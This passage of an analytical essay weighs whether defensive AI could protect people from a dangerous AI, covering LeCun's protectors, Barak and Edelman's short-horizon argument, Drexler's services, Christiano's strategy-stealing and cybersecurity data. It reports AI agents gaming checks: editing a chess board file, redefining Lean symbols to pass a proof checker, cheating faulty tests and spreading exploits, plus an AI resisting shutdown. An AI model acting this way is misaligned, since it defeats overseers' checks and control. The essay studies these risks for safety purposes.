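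The dangerous AI might also get to practise. If a company installed the same protector on thousands of servers, a rival that obtained a copy could search it for weaknesses in private, putting the protector in KataGo's position. Both sides would benefit from keeping their networks secret and changing them often, and whichever side could study a frozen copy of the other would have a large advantage. But secrecy offers only limited protection, since people beat FineArt with an attack that a program had discovered by practising against KataGo.

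### Who chooses where to fight

The Go adversary could only place stones or pass, and KataGo could not switch it off or bribe its operator. A real opponent could act outside the specialist's domain. OpenAI's o3, a general system, did this against the specialised chess engine Stockfish by editing the file that stored the board, and Stockfish had no way to detect the edit.

Google DeepMind saw a similar problem in an experiment with 100 agents that worked on mathematical proofs under instructions not to cheat. The agents wrote their proofs in Lean, a formal language in which a program can check every step. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes how one agent found that it could redefine the symbols in a theorem, which made an unproved conjecture trivially true although its text looked the same. The checker searched for four forbidden commands,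 and this trick used none of them. The platform automatically added accepted proofs to a shared library, where other agents found the false ones, and the group soon appeared to have solved all 34 remaining problems. A proof checker can check every step of a proof correctly and still accept a proof of the wrong statement.

The choice of ground also affects which side is really specialised. Suppose that a defender and an attacker have equal computing power and there are ten ways into a network. If the defender divides its effort equally, it spends a tenth on each route, while the attacker can spend everything on one. By LeCun's own reasoning, the attacker should then win, because it is the specialist where the fight takes place. The positions are reversed if the defender knows where the dangerous AI is running and can strike first, since the AI then has to protect its power supply, network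 connections and every copy of itself. (Laws that limit what a defender may do could make such a first strike slower or impossible.)

LeCun's claim is therefore most plausible when people know what they are fighting and can choose where to fight it. His "every time" is too strong, because the adversary lost some games even in Go, where both conditions held.

### Whether people could trust the protector

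LeCun answered the objection that armed protectors could themselves have the wrong objective by saying that they would be more like police than soldiers, with a "jurisdiction" that covered only AI systems, not humans. But a jurisdiction only limits what the protectors are permitted to do, so something would have to enforce it against machines built to overpower other machines.

A rough calculation shows how trustworthy a protector would have to be. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a capable AI turns on people, and that a protector would stop it 80% of the time. A perfectly reliable protector then cuts the risk from 10% to 2%. Now suppose that the protector also has a 10% chance of turning on people, independently of the first system, and that nothing could stop it. The total risk is

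0.10 + 0.90 × 0.02 = 0.118,

or 11.8%, which is higher than with no protector at all. With these figures, the protector reduces the risk only if its own chance of turning on people is below about 8%.

A narrow purpose might help the protector meet this standard. A device that can only cut the power to one building could cause limited harm if it had a bad objective, whereas a system that can break into any computer could cause a catastrophe. But the limits that make a protector safer also tend to make it easier to evade.

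LeCun also suggested that if AI systems became intelligent enough to stop people from setting their objectives, people could build similarly powerful AI systems to set those objectives. He compared this to a generative adversarial network, in which one neural network produces images, such as faces, and another, the discriminator, learns to distinguish them from real photographs. Each improves by competing with the other.

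Bengio answered that such learned judges tend to be biased. He pointed out that in actor-critic learning, a method in which one network acts and another estimates how well it is doing, engineers use the critic's estimates to reduce noise in training and not as the objective itself. If the discriminator stops learning while the image generator continues, the generator tends to converge on a single kind of output that the discriminator accepts. KataGo's estimate of its own winning chances had the same weakness. It was accurate in ordinary games, but an adversary that trained against a frozen copy found positions where it was confidently wrong. A protector that relied on a fixed, learned judgement of what is dangerous could fail in the same way. (How well weaker judges do in practice is a separate question.)

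### Guards built from the same kind of system

Companies will probably build many guards from the same models as the systems they watch, or from similar ones. Vaid's experiments suggest what could go wrong. Agents had to solve programming problems with one faulty test, which no correct program could pass. They were told not to cheat by writing code just to satisfy the test, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. Only 7% of agents working alone cheated, compared with 94% of those that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted.

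Approval had a large effect on whether agents cheated. Agents with no teammate's work to copy cheated in 30 of 68 cases if they were told that code passing the visible tests counted as accepted, and in 4 of 68 if they were not. When the shared record included a note that an audit had reversed a cheat's acceptance and penalised the cheater, the share of agents who copied the cheat fell from 96% to 68%. The cheat also gave agents a working method, which may be why so many still copied it after the reversal.

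In the experiment most relevant to LeCun's plan, a reviewer built from the same model as the workers approved only 1 of 172 cheats. A system can therefore be a good reviewer of copies of itself, at least when checking is its only job and the cheating is easy to see. But the cheating still spread, because other agents could see what the reviewer had rejected. Of the 172 workers who later saw the cheat in the record, 59 cheated as well, although the record nearly always marked it as rejected. Vaid suggests testing whether deleting rejected cheats from the record would help.

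Warnings from honest agents worked much better before a cheat had been accepted than afterwards. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated when the record did not label the cheat, and 82% did when the record labelled it as accepted. In another experiment with unlabelled work, one cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat. One warning reduced this to 12, and two warnings reduced it to 2. Guards that warn other agents early could prevent much of the spread.

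Using guards from a different developer might also help. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat, while every OpenAI model Vaid tested became more likely to cheat. But Vaid notes that Hu and colleagues found an earlier Claude model copying such cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5, so a model that resists in one setting may not in another. Most of Vaid's experiments used a single OpenAI model, and all involved programming problems with one faulty test. Copying a forbidden shortcut is also very different from joining another AI in a fight against people.

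Similar behaviour has nevertheless spread outside controlled experiments. Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes OpenAI agents that learned exploits from one another through a message board. There is no evidence that any of them tried to report or stop the others. The incident shows that people cannot count on agents to police one another unless someone has given them that job. Honest agents might not have joined in, since these agents probably found the board only because they were already looking for ways to cheat.

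## People using short-horizon AI against an AI with long-term plans

Besides using bounded AI as guards against a more capable system, people could use it to write secure software, search networks for intruders or design equipment. The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argued in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over* (2022) that people would be using short-horizon AI against a long-horizon AI, rather than competing with it alone. The long-horizon AI might have short-horizon tools too.

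Short-horizon AI produces work that people can judge soon after it is done, such as a program or a design for a bridge. The bridge has to stand for decades, but engineers can test the design before anyone builds it. Long-horizon AI forms and carries out its own plans over months or years, such as a strategy to raise a company's value over the next decade. Nobody can be confident that such a strategy works until the company has tried it. Short-horizon AI is limited in how far ahead it plans, but it may have as much knowledge and computing power as its rival.

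Barak and Edelman expected AI to surpass people at software engineering, hacking and parts of scientific research, and they accepted for the sake of argument that long-horizon AI is possible. They considered their conclusions more likely true than false, but not proven.

### What a takeover would require

According to Barak and Edelman, people would lose control only if both of these hypotheses were true:

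1. There will be a powerful AI with long-term goals.
2. In several key domains, only AI systems with long-term goals will be powerful.

Barak and Edelman direct their argument at the second hypothesis, because a hostile long-horizon AI could exist and still lose. Suppose it finds security flaws a hundred times faster than any human expert. That speed would probably be decisive against experts who work by hand. But if people have a short-horizon AI that finds flaws just as fast, they can repair many of them before an attack, and the hostile AI's remaining advantage is its ability to plan. Barak and Edelman hoped that such tools would let people write far more software that is mathematically proven to be secure.

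The line between short-horizon and long-horizon work is not always clear. Barak and Edelman class scientific papers as short-horizon work, but a reader pointed out that Richard Hamilton outlined a way to prove the Poincaré conjecture, a problem in geometry, long before Grigori Perelman turned it into a proof. If the best science needs plans like Hamilton's, people who used only short-horizon AI would fall behind in research as well as in strategy.

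### How much foresight is worth

Barak and Edelman doubt the second hypothesis mainly because greater skill at processing information helps less as the horizon gets longer. Their example is weather forecasting. Computer models beat simple rules by a wide margin a few days ahead, but further ahead even the best model does little better than the average for the time of year.

Suppose the error in a forecast doubles every two days, and the forecast is useless once the error has grown 32-fold. That takes five doublings, so the forecast is useful for ten days. Measurements 1,000 times as accurate would allow about ten more doublings, which would extend the useful forecast to about 30 days but still leave it useless for predicting next year.

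They think that business and politics are similar, and support this with data on Swedish men. Dal Bó and colleagues matched men's occupations to their scores on the army's entrance tests:

| Occupation | Average score | Standard deviations above the mean | Annual earnings (thousand kronor) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 7.4 | 1.2 | 640 |
| Economists | 7.0 | 1.0 | 530 |
| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 0.9 | 568 |
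| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 0.85 | 1,926 |
| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 0.7 | 802 |
| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | 6.2 | 0.6 | 1,046 |
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 5.8 | 0.4 | 675 |

Doctors score higher on these tests than the heads of large companies, who earn three times as much. Barak and Edelman argue that if the skill the tests measure were the key to leadership, chief executives would come from the top 0.1% of scores, about three standard deviations above the mean.

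This is weak evidence. The test has a nine-point scale with a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2, so even a perfect score is only two standard deviations above the mean. Among chief executives, the average score rises with company size, as one would expect if the skill mattered to the job. The table also compares people only with other people, so it can't show how much better than people an AI could do the job.

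The weather argument is stronger, but it concerns prediction, and a long plan may require patience more than prediction. The hostile AI systems in Karnofsky's story rent servers, earn money and buy equipment. Each step succeeds or fails within days or weeks, so the systems could keep adjusting their plan without predicting the world five years ahead. Another reader of Barak and Edelman's essay objected that Barak and Edelman would have to show that no long plan could give an AI a large advantage, since the AI would have to find only one.

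### Learning from rewards that come late

Barak and Edelman also expected long-horizon AI to be hard to train. In reinforcement learning, a system tries out actions, and training strengthens those that lead to a reward. Suppose that the reward comes only after H steps, and that each step has a probability d of leading to a dead end. The chance of reaching the reward is then

(1 − d)^H.

If d is 1%, the system succeeds in 37% of its attempts at a task of 100 steps. At a task of 1,000 steps, it succeeds in only 0.004%, or about one attempt in 23,000, so it has very few successes to learn from. A company also cannot go back to last spring and launch a different product, the way a chess program can go back to an earlier position and try another move.

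The same formula suggests that training can succeed by starting with shorter tasks. If this practice reduces d to 0.1%, the system completes 37% of its attempts at 1,000 steps. A system that makes a tenth as many fatal mistakes can thus manage tasks ten times as long. Programming suits this training especially well because the system can restart from a saved copy and automatic tests can check the result.

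In 2022, reinforcement learning had achieved little outside games and other simple settings. It has since driven large gains in programming and mathematics, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures part of this progress with a "time horizon". A model with a five-hour time horizon has an estimated 50% chance of completing a task that takes a human expert five hours, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The model may finish much sooner, so a time horizon measures how difficult the task is, not how long the model can work alone.

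In January 2026, the longest time horizon METR had measured was about five hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) recalls predicting then that it would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20% chance of exceeding 40. According to Faisal (2026) in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, by November OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and time horizons were doubling every 3.6 months.

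The trend in METR's time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated METR's results, allowing for uncertainty about how long people need for each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10%. But if METR's human testers were consistently faster or slower than other experts by a typical amount, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3, so a 40-hour horizon could be anywhere from 17 to 92 hours.

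How much an AI must improve to handle tasks ten times as long depends on the length it starts from. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that 30-minute tasks were hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute tasks. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rose steadily with length. Going from 30 minutes to five hours therefore required much more improvement than going from three minutes to 30.

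AI does worse on the jobs people assign at work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents in OpenAI's own research completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without help. They did well at checking on training runs but failed 75% of complex programming tasks that involved running trained models. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the writer Ramez Naam compared horizons extrapolated from METR's tests with those OpenAI and Google observed in their own work, all for an 80% success rate. He found that the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's.

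A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so if performance on real work grew as fast as METR's horizons, it would trail them by about 18 months. Naam found that performance on real work grew more slowly than that at OpenAI between June and October, so the lag may be longer. Even so, Barak and Edelman's expectation that training on long tasks would work poorly has not held up for tasks with a clear test of success. But they had in mind plans that take years, and a week of programming is still much closer to the short-horizon work they expected AI to do well.

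They also suggested that engineers could extract useful short-horizon parts from a long-horizon system. Their example is AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. Parts of it inspired improvements to Stockfish, another chess program. But winning a chess game is a short-horizon goal by their own definition, so the example shows that engineers can reuse ideas from one short-horizon system in another. A long-horizon system's most useful abilities may still be hard to separate from its planning.

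### A firm with an AI chief executive

Barak and Edelman imagine two competing firms. One has a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers, and the other consists entirely of AI. Both can use equally good AI engineers, so the main difference is who sets the strategy.

The human executive can ask an AI adviser for proposals with reasons, such as selling a product at a loss to gain market share, and then check whether market share rises. The AI executive might choose a strategy that it cannot explain this way. A chess engine may sacrifice its queen because it has a good answer to every possible reply, and the only full explanation is an enormous tree of moves. A company would have to follow such a strategy for years on trust. Barak and Edelman doubt that corporate boards would agree to this, or that such strategies would work well in a world as unpredictable as ours.

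The importance of strategy depends on how much more often the AI executive would be right. Suppose that each firm makes one big decision a year. A good decision raises the firm's value by 10%, a bad one leaves it unchanged, and the human executive is right 55% of the time. After 20 years the all-AI firm would on average be larger by the following amounts:

| How often the AI executive is right | Average advantage after 20 years |
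|---|---|
| 57% | 4% |
| 65% | 21% |
| 75% | 46% |

If the world is as chaotic as Barak and Edelman think, the first row may be realistic, and an advantage that small would seldom decide a conflict. If the last row were right, people would have good reason to worry. A record of real decisions could reveal a large advantage fairly quickly, since about 90 decisions by each side would usually be enough to tell 75% from 55%. Telling 57% from 55% would take nearly 10,000. Even a chief executive's whole career contains too few major decisions to measure a small difference in skill, and Barak and Edelman note that Steve Jobs had very different results at Apple and at NeXT.

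OpenAI already works somewhat like the firm with a human executive. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) described how the company's agents carry out well-defined research tasks, some of which would take a skilled researcher a few days. People set the priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to release a system. OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028 and says people would still supervise it.

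Current AI also seems to be worse than people at the kind of judgement an executive needs. For its November update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), METR tried models on work with no automatic test of success. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff judged none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Epoch AI, a research group, tried six models on its own work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee, according to Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

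These results favour the human executive for now, but for a different reason from the one Barak and Edelman gave. AI is more likely to have failed at designing evaluations because training works less well when success is hard to define or slow to confirm than because the world is chaotic. Chaos would make people fail too, and METR's staff regularly design useful evaluations. The training obstacle may not last. METR rated the newest models "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

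### AI as a set of services

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer K. Eric Drexler had already proposed a way to organise AI so that people kept the executive's role. AI would provide a growing range of services, each of which would perform a bounded task and then stop. A translation service, for example, might need vast knowledge of history, chemistry and psychology to translate a text well, but it wouldn't need to plan beyond that text. One of the services would develop new services, so AI could keep improving without any single system improving itself.

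Drexler's services are each limited in scope and planning horizon, but together they could do almost any task. He argues that people would therefore have very capable help before anyone built a hostile long-horizon agent. They could use the services to find weaknesses in their defences, install better defences and watch for physical preparations for an attack, while no such agent existed to oppose them. Drexler points out that a system has one of Bostrom's "cognitive superpowers" only if it far surpasses the rest of the world at some important task, so an AI that was brilliant at hacking would not have a hacking superpower if defenders were just as good.

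This depends on people preparing in time. Drexler acknowledges that the same services could help someone build a dangerous agent, or could strengthen a criminal or a government with bad intentions.

This approach also depends on bounded tasks producing bounded behaviour. Barak and Edelman give a reason to expect this. Suppose an AI programmer earns a reward for each program that passes its tests, and also writes the tests for its future programs. It could give up one reward by writing a faulty test that would make all its later work easy. But if training rewards each task separately, it does not favour that sacrifice, so Barak and Edelman would not expect the AI to develop a long-term plan.

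The argument is reasonable in that a short planning horizon makes a years-long plot less likely, but a system can still do serious harm within one task. The OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face were trying to do well on a single cybersecurity test. Barak and Edelman thought that developers could probably prevent a system from exploiting flaws in its measure of success, but in Gray Swan's tests, some current models still did so in more than half of their runs.

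### Whether people would keep the decisions

Drexler's plan and the firm with a human executive both require people to keep making the important decisions. Gwern Branwen argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that competition would make this difficult. A "tool", in Karnofsky's sense, works out the best action and shows it to a person, while an "agent" takes the action itself.

Branwen argues on economic grounds that the slowest step limits the speed of the whole process. Suppose a job takes nine hours of work and one hour of human review. If AI does the work 100 times faster, the job takes 0.09 + 1 = 1.09 hours, and the review takes up more than 90% of that time. A rival that hands the review to equally fast AI finishes in 0.1 hours. In financial trading such a delay would be ruinous, so firms let programs trade on their own. This can also be costly, as in 2012, when faulty software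 at the trading firm Knight Capital lost about $440 million in 45 minutes, before people could work out what was wrong.

People can also make the team's decisions worse. In "advanced chess", each side is a person with a chess engine, and in the 1990s such teams regularly beat engines playing alone. According to Branwen, by about 2007 human mistakes, even clicks on the wrong square, increasingly decided games. Barak and Edelman mention in a footnote that there seem to have been no major advanced chess tournaments since AlphaZero, presumably because the human no longer added anything. This is a warning for their proposal, because people with AI help lost the advantage they once had over AI alone.

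Branwen also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools. An agent can choose which data to learn from and which experiments to run, and it can always do what a tool does by taking no other action. The best agent is therefore at least as good as the best tool. As Branwen notes, this assumes that the agent has learned when not to act, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face had not. The comparison also covers only how well a system achieves its objective, not the harm that an agent with a bad objective could do.

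Barak and Edelman can accept much of this, because their short-horizon AI includes systems that drive cars and trade shares. They want to leave strategy to people, and Drexler argues that speed matters much less in strategy. The United States has revised its nuclear strategy over decades, yet the strategy provides for an immediate response to an attack. People can also decide in advance what AI may do in an emergency. An AI that could make excellent decisions could also suggest excellent options, and a person could choose among them quickly.

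But whoever draws up the options strongly influences the choice. Branwen cites the researcher Stuart Armstrong's concern that an AI's summary might leave out a serious disadvantage of its proposal. People also tend to check a system less as they come to trust it. Developers have commercial reasons to build agents, too. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, published to accompany Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that AI companies build agents because their users want them, and that training AI to be more effective tends to make it act more like an agent anyway.

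Whether boards and governments also hand over strategy will probably depend on how much better AI is at it. Suppose an AI executive might turn on a firm and destroy it, and the owner cares only about the firm's average value. If the AI would otherwise make the firm 4% more valuable, the owner should refuse when the chance of this is above about 4%. If it would make the firm 46% more valuable, the owner would gain on average even with a 31% chance of losing everything. This calculation leaves out harm to people outside the firm. A large strategic advantage would therefore give people a stronger reason to put a long-horizon AI in charge, and it would also make that AI harder to defeat.

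## Whether human goals are harder to defend than a simple proxy goal

Even if people kept control of strategy and had AI as capable as their rival, what they want might put them at a disadvantage. The usual example is an AI whose only objective is to make paperclips. It could poison a river or start a war if that helped it make more of them. People need clean water, and they also want freedom, company, beauty and much else. They disagree about which of these matter most, and they have to stay alive and well informed to resolve that disagreement.

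A system with a proxy objective can sacrifice whatever that objective leaves out, which makes it dangerous to people and might also help it win.

### Copying the rival's plan

In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2019) gave a reason to think this disadvantage might be small. Suppose that people control 99% of the world's resources and a misaligned AI, whose objective differs from theirs, controls 1%. People could divide into 99 groups, each with as many resources as the AI and each following the same kind of plan. If the AI builds factories and reinvests the profits, so does each group. None of the 100 competitors then has an advantage, so each has an expected 1% share of the influence over the long-run future, and people's combined share is 99%.

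The name "strategy-stealing" comes from an argument in game theory. If the second player in noughts and crosses had a plan that always won, the first player could make any opening move and then win by following the same plan, since an extra mark never hurts. The two players can't both win, so no such plan exists. Christiano's version, which doesn't require spying despite the name, assumes that for any plan a misaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, people with similar resources have a comparable plan for gaining a similar amount of flexible influence.

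Flexible influence is influence that people can use later for whatever they then decide. Money is flexible, unlike a warehouse of paperclips. People would therefore copy the AI's plan except for its last step. They would buy the same kinds of mines and build the same kinds of factories, but keep the proceeds. Flexibility matters because people don't yet know what they want in the long run, and they might lose the race if they had to decide first.

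The 99% figure rests on a theorem in Jessica Taylor's *Strategies for Coalitions in Unit-Sum Games*. In these games, each player chooses an action and receives a nonnegative share of a prize, and the shares add up to 1. The game is also symmetric, so if two players swapped actions, they would swap shares. Taylor proved that for any whole number k above 1, a coalition with at least (k − 1)/k of the players can expect at least (k − 1)/k of the prize if it knows how the other side chooses its actions. With k = 100, both fractions are 99%.

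In the proof, the AI picks a mine at random and puts all its money into it. Each of the coalition's 99 groups does the same, choosing independently with the same probabilities. The AI and the 99 groups then have the same prospects, so each expects 1/100 of the prize. The coalition doesn't need to know which mines are rich, because the truth about the mines affects the prospects of the AI and every group equally. It also doesn't need to keep a secret among all its members, since only people in the same group have to coordinate.

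Smaller majorities have weaker guarantees. A coalition with just under two-thirds of the players is guaranteed only half the prize, and a commenter on Taylor's post reported games in which it can get no more. In other games, a majority can do far better than it would by copying the other players. Suppose everyone chooses one of 1,000 passwords, and those who choose the most popular one divide the prize. A majority that secretly agrees on a random password takes nearly everything, because an outsider has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of guessing it. Christiano likewise expects that a large majority of people could often just stop a misaligned minority.

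Real contests differ from Taylor's games in ways that could favour the AI. As Taylor points out, the best action depends on one's situation, so a plan to buy the mine next door is useless to a group without a mine next door. Her players also choose at the same time and divide a prize that nobody can destroy. A hidden AI might be able to strike before people knew there was a contest, leaving them no chance to use an equally good plan.

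It is also unclear how people would come to hold 99% of resources. In a comment on Christiano's essay, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah agreed that people with that share, aligned AI and no infighting would probably keep it. He was more worried that companies would fail to align their systems and deploy them anyway, which could leave misaligned systems with most of the resources.

### Where copying breaks down

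Christiano listed eleven ways that the assumption could fail. He concluded that it "isn't really true", but is close enough to true that people can act as if it were and then examine the exceptions. When 23 of his readers estimated the probability that he was right about this, the median was 28%. Kokotajlo, who wrote about commitment races, gave 21%.

The exception that Christiano considers most important is a failure of alignment. If people can build very capable AI but can't make it pursue what they want, then "build a very capable AI" is a good plan only for someone who already wants what the AI will want. A partial failure could also be costly. Suppose that people make their AI safer by having it wait for approval or avoid risky actions, and their resources grow more slowly as a result. If the AI starts with 1% of resources and grows by 30% a year, it catches up after the following times:

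| People's annual growth | Years until the AI has as much as people |
|---|---|
| 29% | 595 |
| 25% | 117 |
| 20% | 57 |
| 10% | 28 |

People therefore have centuries to improve their methods or remove the rival if the handicap is small, but they could lose their majority within a generation if it is large.

People also want to spend resources on things other than future influence. Suppose people hold 99% of resources and invest a tenth of them, while the AI holds 1% and invests all of it. The AI's share of the total invested is then about 9%. Christiano sees this as a one-time loss, which a majority could partly recover by taxing savers. But if people spent nine-tenths of their income every year, their resources would also grow more slowly, as in the table.

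Some goals are easier to pursue because success is easy to check, which makes it easier to train an AI or run a large institution. Simple goals also make bargaining easier. Two AI systems, one with the goal of making paperclips and the other staples, could agree on an exact formula for combining their goals and then act as one, whereas 99 human groups would probably argue for years about how to combine theirs. Christiano suggests that the groups could form joint ventures and divide the proceeds without first agreeing on how to use them. They could also hold a lottery for control of the combined resources, which would leave each group's expected share unchanged. Few governments seem likely to accept a 1 in 99 chance of controlling everything, so the joint ventures seem more realistic.

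The need to keep people alive is another weakness. An AI that wants only paperclips could threaten to release an engineered plague, a threat people could not make in return. They could instead threaten its power stations and chip factories, and Christiano notes that machines might depend on these as much as people depend on ecosystems. An AI that serves people also needs them alive to learn what they want. Christiano mentions freezing some people and reviving them later as a last resort, though he thinks this will almost certainly be unnecessary.

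An opponent could also leave people alive and change their minds. If an aligned AI's objective is to do whatever Paul wants, someone who manipulates Paul gains control of the AI. Paul could protect himself by talking to people only under strict controls, but few people would accept such a life. And if it is easier to persuade people to maximise some simple quantity than to protect a complicated set of values, supporters of the simple goal have a method that their opponents can't copy.

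Threats are a problem even when nobody is deceived. Christiano imagines that 1% of agents threaten to destroy the world unless they get half of it. The other 99% can't make the same threat, because they would lose far more than they could gain. As in the game of Chicken, the threat works only if the majority believes it and hasn't already committed to refusing. Christiano is unsure how serious this is but says it could be "a big deal". He worries less about reckless agents who destroy the world by accident, because he thinks destroying it deliberately is much easier.

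He is also less concerned about values changing between human generations, since people may reasonably want their descendants to make up their own minds. His remaining exception is civilisations inside computer simulations, which he does not think break the assumption in any obvious way.

### Plans that the user can't follow

The computer engineer Wei Dai objected that an aligned AI might be unable to copy a superhuman plan because it defers to people. If an AI does only what its user currently wants and understands, it can't carry out a plan the user doesn't understand. It will also go along with the user's mistakes, which a misaligned AI can exploit. Dai compared this to playing chess against a superhuman program. A person may see that the program is getting better positions, but can only respond by letting another AI choose every move with the sole aim of winning.

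Christiano replied that the user's instructions could be much broader than Dai assumed. Instead of asking the AI to start a car company, the user could ask it to make money and keep the user in control of the company and its profits. The AI could then use everything a misaligned system might discover about which resources are valuable. When Christiano wrote of what the user wants, he meant what the user would want after careful thought, which may include things the user hasn't considered.

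In response, Dai warned that an AI acting on its own estimate of what its user would want after careful thought might conclude that the user would want it to keep running, and so resist being switched off. Christiano acknowledged that people may want to make AI systems always accept correction, even if those people would sometimes prefer otherwise on reflection.

That seems sensible, but it doesn't fully answer Dai. An AI can accept an off-switch and still follow plans that its user doesn't understand. The user then has the power to stop a bad plan but may not recognise one in time. Strategy-stealing against a more capable rival therefore depends on people being able to trust, or at least check, work that they couldn't have done themselves. (Whether a weaker overseer can do this is a separate question.)

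### Defenders who must obey the law

The defender in LeCun's plan may also need legal permission to act. In *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World*, Otto and SammyDMartin (2025) point out that people or companies own the defending AI and are liable for what it does. A rogue AI can break into servers, pay helpers with stolen money and lie to anyone, while a law-abiding defender generally can't enter someone else's computer even to remove the rogue AI.

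The defender's powers would depend on who runs it. A private security company may protect its clients' systems but do little outside them. Police have wider powers, but can usually use them only after a crime and within their own country. If an AI could gain power without breaking any law, for example by persuasion, the police might never have grounds to intervene. An army or intelligence service can act abroad, though the other country may treat this as an act of war. The owner of the dangerous AI might refuse to help, because they think it is safe or because they want it to take over.

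Lawful defenders have advantages too, including public trust, legal access to money and staff, and help from the authorities. They can also build several layers of defence. If three layers each miss 10% of attacks and fail independently, only 0.1% of attacks get through. But strong layers against hacking don't stop an engineered virus. If an AI could take over by any of ten routes, and defenders had a 99% chance of blocking each, they would block all ten only about 90% of the time (0.99¹⁰). Otto and SammyDMartin judge that biology currently strongly favours the attacker, although they call their estimates for each domain speculative. In a reply to a reader, they wrote that there is no consensus on whether attackers or defenders would win overall.

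Steve Byrnes is more pessimistic in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* (2022). Byrnes argues that good AGIs (AIs that can do most of the intellectual work people can) would often fail to stop bad ones, partly because people wouldn't trust them with enough power and partly because attack is easier than defence. In an earlier essay, which Max Ra quotes, Byrnes lists things that a rogue AGI could do and a good one couldn't, such as stealing, spreading disinformation and causing blackouts or pandemics. The rogue AGI also wouldn't have to coordinate people who disagree.

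Byrnes considers more drastic solutions. Governments could forcibly prevent anyone from building AGI, or people could build friendly AGIs that don't accept correction and let them defend the world. A catastrophe might also persuade people to build an enormous defence system. He thinks people are unlikely to do any of these, and each could end badly. A defender that nobody can correct, for instance, would have to be very trustworthy to reduce the overall risk, as LeCun's protector would.

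Laws are easier to change than human biology, and a government could give a defender emergency powers in advance. But Otto and SammyDMartin warn that looser rules could themselves threaten citizens. The defender's legal disadvantage therefore depends partly on how much freedom people are willing to risk for protection.

### Values that win by wasting resources

In his July 2025 talk *Can goodness compete?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asked whether good values would survive even if people solved the technical problem of alignment. He distinguished two dangers that people often confuse. One is an arms race, in which both sides spend more than they would like, so both would gain from an agreement to stop. The other is that one side has an advantage because of what it values, in which case agreements don't help.

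Carlsmith's main example is an AI with "locust-like" values, which wants only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. If it were competing with people to settle distant galaxies, a competitor might be able to reach the next galaxy 1% faster by burning an entire galaxy. People wouldn't do this, because they want to use the galaxy. An AI that wants to make paperclips would rather turn the galaxy into paperclips, so it and people could agree to slow down. The locust-like AI would refuse because it wants to burn the galaxy.

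Moral rules could also be a disadvantage. If lying or causing suffering is sometimes the most effective strategy, an agent that refuses to do either has fewer options. An agent that doesn't reflect may even gain an advantage from mistakes it would regret if it did.

The size of the advantage depends on facts that nobody knows. One commenter thought there was about an 80% chance that defence would be easier than attack in space, letting people keep what they had already settled. On that view, unrestrained locusts would reduce the future's value by about 20%. Carlsmith is surprised at how confident people are about space warfare. He also doubts that one set of values is simply more competitive than another, because the winner can depend on the environment, as when a shark beats a gorilla in water but loses to it on land.

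If locusts would win, people could prevent anyone from creating them or stop them from growing. Carlsmith thinks the best futures probably require a good deal of such restraint, but finds the prospect frightening. An authority strong enough to suppress every dangerous set of values could also suppress harmless ones, or stop society from learning and changing. Acting early would be safer, because there would be few locusts and a little enforcement would be enough.

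### Software flaws as a test of attack and defence

Much of this disagreement depends on the offence-defence balance, which is how much a defender must spend to stop an attack of a given cost. *You don't understand the offense defense balance pt 1* argues that there is no single balance. The balance does vary between fields, but computer security offers unusually good data because attackers and defenders there both already use AI.

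Security researchers give each publicly known software flaw a number in a catalogue called CVE. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 new entries for 2026 by 13 November, while another tracker counted 48,150 in all of 2025. VulnCheck attributes most of the surge to people searching for flaws with AI. The share of flaws that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%.

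With that share unchanged, twice as many flaws would mean twice as many exploited flaws. Other counts show a smaller increase. Hinton (2026) reports in *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says* that additions to the US government's list of exploited flaws rose by 37% in a year, while published flaws rose by 105%. Zero Day Clock, a website that tracks exploitation, deliberately does not divide one count by the other, partly because more organisations can now issue CVE numbers. The number of exploited flaws matters more to a defender than the percentage, since an attacker may need only one.

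Finding a flaw protects nobody until someone fixes it. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which lets selected organisations use its Mythos model to find flaws in important software. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, gives VulnCheck's breakdown of Anthropic's public ledger as of 2 November:

| Status in the ledger | Findings |
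|---|---|
| Marked as fixed | 217 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers but not marked as fixed | 4,866 |
| Not yet reported | 193 |
| Duplicates | 1,654 |
| Withdrawn | 419 |
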